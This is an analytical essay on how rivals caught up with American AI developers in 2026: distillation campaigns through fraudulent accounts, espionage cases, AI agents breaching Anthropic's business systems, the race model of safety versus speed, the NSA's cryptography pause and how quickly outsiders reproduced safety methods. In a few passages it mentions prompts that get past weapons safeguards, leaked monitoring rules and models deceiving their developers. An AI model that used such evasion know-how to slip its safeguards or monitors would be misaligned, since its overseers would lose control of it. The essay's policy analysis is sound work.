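They can collect grades and written reasoning as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Anthropic's model, Claude, grade responses against set criteria. DeepSeek could then use the grades as rewards when training its own model. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would give a student model worked examples.

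Distillation does not give the student the teacher's weights or reveal how the developer trained the teacher. A small student also cannot acquire all of the teacher's abilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. R1 answered 71.5 per cent of a set of graduate science questions correctly, while a student with 32 billion weights got 62 per cent and one with 1.5 billion got 34 per cent.

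Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that American companies build into their own models, such as those against helping with biological weapons. If so, distillation spreads dangerous abilities more easily than it spreads the protections against them.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Yusuf Mahmood, who later gave evidence to the committee, OpenAI alleged that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using elaborate methods to copy American models' abilities. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models that month, according to Just Security. Anthropic published the most detailed figures, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude, which Anthropic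 does not sell in China.

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June letter to two senators. According to The Standard, the company said that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
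| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that would pass Chinese censorship |

The Washington think tank SCSP notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts. Anthropic also has a stake in the claim, since it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips. But it had direct access to the records, and says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers.

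Such campaigns are hard to spot, perhaps because the activity on each account can look ordinary. The Alibaba total averages about 26 exchanges a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might make. Anthropic says it recognises a campaign from the pattern across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at one narrow ability.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In the 1940s, Soviet scientists could wait months for a courier to bring Fuchs's answers to their questions.

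The US government took up the accusations in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a warning reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars was misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring this data.

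None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). The commerce ministry had already replied to an American accusation against Moonshot that summer. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation is common in both countries, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

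The second part of that answer is true. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and American companies have also drawn on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing one of its main products on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that Thinking Machines used the same model to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5's weights for anyone to use, while Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of breaking its terms and using false accounts.

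### How much of the catching-up distillation explains

The American agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, among other models, to train V3 and R1. This cannot be right as written, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and both of those American models came out that August. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1. If so, most of the models they list do not help explain how the original R1 caught up so quickly with OpenAI's first reasoning models.

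The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and restrictions on it began on 12 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had at most 37 days to collect the data, train on it and prepare the release. Epoch AI uses three months as a typical length for a full training run. The Fable 5 data could therefore have improved Kimi K3 late in its training, but most of the model's ability must have come from elsewhere, possibly including older American models.

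Epoch AI tentatively concluded that a company using distillation could get close to the leaders' general abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not with ten times less, which was roughly the disadvantage many Chinese companies faced. Developers had distilled R1 into other models with about 4 billion tokens of text, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

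By the same figures, the exchanges Anthropic detected could not have given DeepSeek most of the tokens it needed. If MiniMax got 100 billion tokens from 13 million exchanges, each exchange supplied about 7,700. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have supplied little more than 1 billion, well short of the 4 billion used to distil R1. DeepSeek may have taken far more from OpenAI, or from accounts that Anthropic missed.

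Developers use distilled text mainly to prepare a model for a later stage of training, according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Its author works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on other models' outputs. In the later stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and is rewarded for correct ones. The author thinks the big gains in ability come from this stage. If so, a rival that distils still has to build the problems and pay for the computing. The author also thinks Chinese companies could hire experts in China to write similar text, and distil mostly because it is cheaper and easier.

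The timing partly supports the view that other causes mattered more. According to SCSP's reading of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and 3 in January 2025. By November 2025 the gap had grown to 9 points, although the agencies describe increasing numbers of Chinese companies distilling American models that year. The gap might have grown faster without distillation, so the timing is not conclusive. SCSP also warns that test scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from copied ability.

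Chinese engineering has also contributed. A language model compares each piece of a text with the others, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had found ways to make these calculations about ten times simpler. American export controls gave them a strong reason to look for such methods by limiting their supply of the best chips.

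Distillation probably saved Chinese companies a good deal of computing and some months of work, but it was probably not the main source of their progress. Blocking it now may achieve less than it would have in 2024. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models have become good enough to serve as teachers, so a developer no longer needs Claude or GPT. These models are weaker than the leading American ones, but nobody can cut off access to weights that people have already downloaded.

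### Insiders and intruders

The clearest public account of an insider taking AI secrets comes from the court case against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to his 2024 indictment, Ding copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described the chips in Google's data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work together to train a model. While still working at Google, he became chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Google learned about the second company in December 2023, after he had presented it to investors in Beijing. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

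Ding's copying went unnoticed for about a year and a half, longer than the usual lag between American and Chinese models. But the files described machines, so whoever received them would still have had to make or buy the chips. In a document quoted in the indictment, Ding's company said it had experience with Google's platform and only needed to copy and upgrade it. British scientists returning from Los Alamos had been similarly confident about explosive lenses.

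Much less is known about a case at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 police arrested one of its engineers, whom the authorities accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. *OpenAI employee arrested* (TechSpot, October 2026) reports that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed its models' weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. A recording of executives could reveal what a company plans to build and which methods it considers promising. That might help a rival choose its own research but would not give it a working model.

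An outsider who breaks into a company's computers could in principle take everything, including the weights. The best-known break-in of that autumn was by Cathedral, a security startup whose researchers said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and breaking its rules for outside testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

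The break-in shows that Anthropic's business systems were vulnerable, but not how well the company guards its model weights. Business systems can still contain useful secrets, because staff discuss their work in internal messages. Cathedral also announced its break-in, which a foreign intelligence service would not do.

### Papers, staff and product launches

Rivals learned much of what they know about AI by legal means. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and any company could use it. The leading American companies now publish less about their best models, but Chinese developers still release both weights and methods. Epoch AI notes that large companies still read the academic literature and can copy smaller ones, just as smaller ones copy them. When both sides gain equally from a published method, the gap between them stays the same.

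People carry knowledge in both directions too. Yang Zhilin, who co-founded and runs Moonshot, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, according to Fortune. This was open academic training, so a rule protecting company secrets would not have stopped it. Staff who leave a company also take tacit knowledge with them, as Gernot Zippe did when he brought Soviet centrifuge methods to Virginia. But Epoch AI finds that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. One likely reason is that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. On balance, staff movement probably helps the American companies.

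A product launch proves to rivals that a capability is possible, as OpenAI's first reasoning model did for DeepSeek and several other companies. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information.

Knowing that a method works does not shorten a rival's training run. Epoch AI assumes that a run takes about three months, so even a company that fully understood a new method on the day it launched would need that long to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. If they were getting the leaders' complete methods by any route, they would have less need for experiments.

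### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A mathematical dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from independent discovery. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the most famous open problems in mathematics was whether a smooth flow obeying these equations can reach infinite speed, or "blow up". On 8 September OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

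The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reported in September 2026 that Buckmaster, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

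Both sides could be telling the truth as they know it. Someone at OpenAI might have heard only that a rival group was making progress with a certain approach. That would have been enough to make the approach worth trying, even if nobody at the company saw any of the work. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (Terence Tao, November 2026) describes a proof that fluids can blow up without any outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge released on 20 November. The proof makes it more credible that they had serious work in September, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI knew.

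Dates are less useful for distinguishing a leak from independent discovery when a machine can finish a search in under four days. GCHQ's mathematicians took nearly four years to get from the idea of a cipher without a shared key to a practical one, so a leak during that time might have shown up as a sudden change in a rival's research. If OpenAI had heard a rumour on a Monday and had a proof by Friday, the public dates would be the same as if it had started independently that Monday. Dated internal records of who suggested the method, and why, would be much better evidence.

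Stricter secrecy rules might have prevented a leak, but they could not have stopped OpenAI from finding the proof independently.

### What would happen if the leaders slowed down

In asking what the gap between American and Chinese AI would look like if American companies agreed to slow down for safety without a matching agreement from China, tilmanr and Schaeffer list what China derives from the United States. The list includes distillation, espionage, smuggled chips, returning researchers, training environments that Chinese companies buy, and the help their engineers get from American models in everyday work. MiniMax, for instance, used Anthropic's coding tool to write and review its own software, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. Of these, tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention because it may matter a great deal and looks comparatively fixable.

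In an invented example, a Chinese company is 400 points behind the American leader on a scale of ability and gains 50 points a month. The leader then stops improving.

| Points a month that come from the leader's models | Does the leader still sell access? | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | Yes | 8 months |
| 20 | No | 13 months |
| 40 | No | 40 months |

If the leader keeps selling access, the Chinese company can keep learning from its models until it has nearly caught up. The eight months are a little optimistic for the follower, because it has less to learn from the leader's models as it gets closer to them. If the leader also cuts off access, the time depends almost entirely on how much of its progress the follower made on its own, which nobody has measured well. The example also assumes that the follower can't switch to learning from an open-weight model. If it could,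 the two longer times would be shorter.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible for progress beyond the present American level, but less so for the months in which China is catching up, because the models and algorithms it would copy already exist.

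Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts less weight on know-how. Parrack argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, which will matter more as AI systems take over research because more chips can run more artificial researchers. Although spies cannot copy computing power, smugglers can move chips. PC Watch reports Kratsios's allegation that Moonshot had obtained servers covered by American export controls and was also using some in Thailand to train its models.

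## The case for and against secrecy in AI safety research, 2017–2026

Parrack and others writing about a slowdown ask how much of a lead the American companies would have left. The main argument for secrecy also depends on that lead. A developer far ahead of its rivals can stop to make a model safe, while one with a rival close behind may feel that it cannot. On this view, anything that helps rivals catch up makes everyone less careful. Opponents argue that safety methods are an exception, because a rival that uses them becomes less dangerous.

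### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the first argument mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. Here e measures the enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

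Suppose every team knows all the others' abilities, and the best team leads the second-best by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected value is s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20 per cent chance.

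A less expected result of the model is also that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. The table gives the percentage chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas. A larger μ means that ability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Teams | e | μ | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
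| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

A team takes more risks if it knows it is weak, and a leading team cuts its precautions if it knows a rival is close. When enmity between teams is low, as in the third row, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' abilities than for each to know only its own.

This argument supports hiding each team's progress, but gives little support to classifying safety methods, which reveal much less about a developer's position than the test scores that companies publish with every new model. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and less trust probably means more enmity between teams (e in their model).

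In the model, safety always slows development. One reader objected in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* that an AI may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

The model can also be extended to safety methods that don't slow anyone down, and the result weakens the case for publishing them. Suppose a published method halves whatever risk remains after a team's own precautions. In the first row of the table, where no team knows its own or any other team's ability, both teams respond by dropping all their precautions, and the chance of disaster stays at 50 per cent. With five teams, as in the last row, it falls from 60 to 50 per cent, but it would have fallen to 30 if the teams had kept their precautions. Real companies also worry about customers, lawsuits and their own staff, so they would probably not give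 up the whole safety gain for speed, though they might give up some of it.

### Bostrom's exception for safety methods

People working on AI safety already disagreed about openness in 2016, when Krakovna asked in *Clopen AI* which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gave the fullest early answer, which differs for each kind of information.

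Bostrom worries mainly that sharing source code and scientific results would make the race closer, because developers would then differ only in computing power and data. He imagines a safety mechanism that developers can add only once the rest of the AI is finished, and which takes six months to design and test. In a close race, a developer who does that work loses the lead to a less careful one. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, so a pause of that length would use up nearly all of the American lead. A close race also rules out any safety measure that makes an AI much slower or less capable.

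He makes an exception for safety techniques, writing that openness about them "seems unambiguously good" as long as it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. Most of the later disagreement is about how often it spills over in this way.

### When safety work makes models more capable

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for which Grace studied Szilard's campaign, thought the spillover could be serious. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep most new results internal unless it decided that releasing a particular result would help. MIRI was trying to understand the basic principles of intelligent systems well enough to make them safe, and the same insights might help others build powerful systems sooner. Soares also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask at every step whether an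 idea was safe to share.

Outsiders could then neither correct the work nor build on it. In December 2020 MIRI said that this line of research had largely failed. The problem was very hard, so secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, and outsiders can't check whether it did. The policy also did not test how long such a secret would hold, because there is no sign that a rival tried to get it.

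Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a better-known example of spillover. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind that people prefer. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method partly so that people could teach an AI goals too complicated to write down as a formula. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Classifying the method in 2017 might have slowed the whole industry, but it would also have withheld one of the main ways that developers get models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A rival without such a technique has a model that is both less useful and harder to control.

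Shevlane and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that publication helps would-be attackers only if they can use the result and would not have found it anyway. It helps defenders only if they can find a remedy and put it in place. Computer security researchers usually publish software flaws because the maker can often repair them quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against copying this practice, since many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses in people and institutions that a software update cannot fix.

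By the same test, most safety methods look suitable for publication. Someone who wants to misuse a model gains little from learning how to make it follow its developer's rules more closely, unless the method also makes it more capable.

### What a rival could safely be told

The strongest reason to help a rival is that its accidents may harm others too. In the race model, a team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, and a disaster at 0. Unless enmity is total, the team therefore gains when a rival that is going to win anyway takes more care. It is hard, though, to get the rival to use the method, and to use it for safety instead of speed.

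Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for topics on which the United States and China could work together without much danger. They ask whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. They find two areas promising, namely shared protocols for working safely and verification, meaning technical ways to check that a developer is keeping an agreement. Verification is particularly unsuited to classification, because neither government would accept an inspection tool that only the other understood.

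Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether a safety method works. Bostrom argues that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability. Users notice when a model cannot write working software, but a flawed safeguard may look fine until it is needed. Outsiders can correct this bias, and they may be more willing than a company's own staff to work on safety, since everyone benefits from it. Bostrom sees an exception for an unusually careful and public-spirited group, which outsiders might distract. He also notes that if developers all use the same open code, they may all have the same flaw.

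A government could answer that it would clear outside experts to check classified work. But requiring clearance reduces the number of experts who can take part, as it did in American centrifuge research in the 1960s. Secrecy can also slow the side that imposes it, as Gross found when he studied wartime patents. Bostrom observes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, so a classified programme might struggle to hire the best ones.

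Staff who believe AI is dangerous may also leak safety research. An engineer who believed that a foreign AI might kill everyone unless its developers had a certain safety method would have a stronger reason to share that method than Theodore Hall had to share atomic bomb secrets, and some colleagues would sympathise.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI companies made discoveries in cryptography that the US government wanted to keep secret. The companies treated the early ones as ordinary science. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on the known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both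 sides share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody. In September, Pimpale warned publicly in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) that AI might break the mathematics that protects private messages and web browsing.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

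The public learned of this on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that use different mathematics and should withstand attack by a quantum computer.

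Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both had planned to replace their own cryptography in several years' time, but moved this up to the first half of 2027.

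Meanwhile, the government had gone beyond secrecy about results and sought limits on the research itself. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had paused too. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November.

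Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what customers could do with AI models, and a right to see important findings first. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, notes that nobody could say whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that on 8 December the NSA disputed the accounts of a pause.

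### Arguments over the pause

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who saw what and when. VandeHei also thought the response looked smart.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomed coordination with the security agencies and care over publishing anything that threatened systems in use, but opposed slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried to break it and failed, and Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories". She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article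 in their statement and said that American labs were not the only ones doing research.

Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that industry leaders and independent experts said such restrictions would harm national security. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

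One of Reuters' sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some people thought Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If those figures are right and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead in this one field. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose access to it. The Livermore physicists who designed a bomb from library books had needed clearances for much the same reason.

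The supporters' best reply is that theft would be worse than delay. A Chinese intelligence service that stole a finished attack would get all of it at once, while an American company that has stopped looking for weaknesses has less to steal. This argument is good only while rivals are unlikely to find the weakness themselves.

### What two separate finds suggest about holding time

Two companies found weaknesses within a few months of each other, which suggests that any group with a strong enough model could find one if it looked. The companies did not say in their statement that they found the same weakness. If they found different ones, a rival has several chances of success, which makes the secret even less secure.

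A simple calculation shows how much the withheld dates matter. Suppose each group with a suitable model finds a weakness at random, after an average of m months. Once one group has found it, a second will take another m months on average, so the gap between the two finds is a rough estimate of m. But a single gap is weak evidence. If it was two months, m could reasonably be anything from three weeks to more than three years. A rival with weaker models would first have to catch up, which has recently taken Chinese developers four to eight months.

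The two searches were probably not fully independent either. Researchers at both companies read the same papers, and Anthropic's July results had shown that models could do this kind of work. A Chinese laboratory can read the same papers and has the same evidence that the work is possible.

A rival also has the December warnings, which prove that the weaknesses exist. When IBM's designers discovered their attack on ciphers in the 1970s, they could strengthen DES without telling anyone why, and the secret lasted about 16 years. This time thousands of organisations had to replace their cryptography, so somebody had to tell them. Within days outsiders were trying to work out what the government had left unsaid. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in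 the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common alternative to RSA. Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the technical sense cryptographers use. The guesses may be wrong, but they give a rival a place to look first, much as the deleted sentence in the Smyth Report did for Soviet readers.

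Intelligence agencies may also have already known of the weaknesses. Soghoian asks whether the NSA did, and the same question applies to its Chinese and Russian counterparts. If one of them found the weaknesses years ago, keeping them secret in 2026 did not hide them from that agency.

### A weakness and a safety method

The cryptography case is a weak precedent for classifying safety research. A rival who learns of a weakness in a cipher can use it against the cipher's owner as soon as enough computing power is available, but a rival has to build a safety method into a model to use it, which usually makes that model less threatening to others.

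A weakness can also lose most of its value on a foreseeable date. If Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their cryptography by mid-2027, an attacker will find little to read in their new traffic, so the weakness only has to stay secret for months. Messages already recorded will stay exposed, which is one reason to hurry. A safety method has no such date, so a government that classified one would have to decide each year whether to keep withholding it, and officials rarely lifted the wartime patent orders early.

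The government can publish a warning about a cryptographic weakness and keep the attack secret, because defenders only need to know which cryptography to replace. A warning that models can deceive their developers is much less useful by itself, because the developers still need a method of detecting the deception.

Attacks are also easier to check than safety methods. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can run the code for a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, and see whether it recovers the keys. Partial attacks, like the one on AES, take more expert attention to check. No comparable test shows that a safety method will work on a more capable model in an untried situation, so outside criticism matters more for safety methods than for attacks.

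Some safety research does resemble the cryptographic discoveries. An attacker can immediately use a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons, or the exact rules by which a company's monitors flag suspicious behaviour. Developers can often fix the weakness that the prompt exploits and change the monitoring rules. Goldwasser's distinction works well in these cases, because researchers can keep looking for such problems, tell the developer first, and publish once the fix is in place.

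## How much delay classifying AI safety research would buy

A rival would need much longer to reproduce some kinds of safety research than others. A researcher with one graphics card can test some ideas on a very small model. Other methods make sense only on the most capable models, and some safety work depends more on experience than on ideas.

In most cases where the reproduction time is known, outsiders worked from a published description, which classification would remove. These times are good evidence of how quickly outsiders can reproduce a published method, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they would have found it on their own.

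### Interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. Individual neurons, the model's basic computing units, are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

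A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features again. It turns the list of neuron outputs, x, into a longer list of features, c, and then rebuilds x from c:

c = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Wᵀc

W and b are learned numbers, Wᵀ is the table W with its rows and columns exchanged, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|cᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list, and the second penalises using many features at once. When only a few features are active at a time, each tends to end up with one meaning.

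Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published this method in September 2023, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked at small research organisations and mainly used models with 70 million and 410 million weights. Bricken's team at Anthropic published its own version on 4 October, at most five weeks later.

The two teams were not completely independent. Both started from Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition, and Bricken and colleagues also knew of interim reports by outsiders. If the 2022 paper had been secret, the outsiders would probably have needed longer. But one outside group was in Bristol, where an American classification order would not have applied.

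### Training methods

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022. The developer writes a set of principles, and an AI model judges answers against them instead of people. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure on an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, while Anthropic's original had about 52 billion. The training lowered the success rate of attacks on the model by about 41 per cent and its helpfulness score by about 10 per cent. The model's output also showed signs of degenerating, which Zhang suggests may happen because small models write too poorly to learn from their own answers.

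Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in December 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI published the method but not its data. By April 2025, *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) had described an open version. The team collected 41,000 harmful requests and wrote eight safety policies based on the rules that AI companies publish. DeepSeek's R1 then reasoned about each request under the relevant policy, and an OpenAI model graded the results. The team kept the best thousand examples.

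Training a model with 8 billion weights on this data took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. One slightly smaller model's average score on four safety tests rose from 45 to 93 per cent, while its average on reasoning tests fell from 60 to 57. Wang and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning that OpenAI had also used, so they reproduced the principle but not the whole process. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists another dataset, SafeChain, built with a similar strategy.

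Character training shapes the personality and apparent values of an AI assistant. Anthropic described its version in 2024 without giving full details. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, November 2025) presents what it calls the first open implementation. The researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character and had a stronger model, Z.ai's open-weight GLM 4.5 Air, answer questions in that character. They trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own, then trained it further on 12,000 of its own reflections and conversations with itself. One of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so the paper is only partial evidence of what outsiders could do alone.

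| Method | What outsiders had to start from | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Earlier paper on superposition | September to October 2023 | At most 5 weeks |
| Deliberative alignment | Method, but not the data | December 2024 to April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Character training | Partial description | 2024 to November 2025 | About 1 to 2 years |
| Constitutional AI on a small model | Published method | December 2022 to April 2025 | 28 months |

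The longest interval was for a method that Anthropic had published, so these times depend on when somebody took an interest as well as on how hard the work was. Zhang was also not competing with anyone, and the model in that experiment did not exist until 2024.

### What Chinese institutions already do

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which also says that 20 of the 28 main research groups were at universities. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, but they suggest that many more people are doing this research than two years ago.

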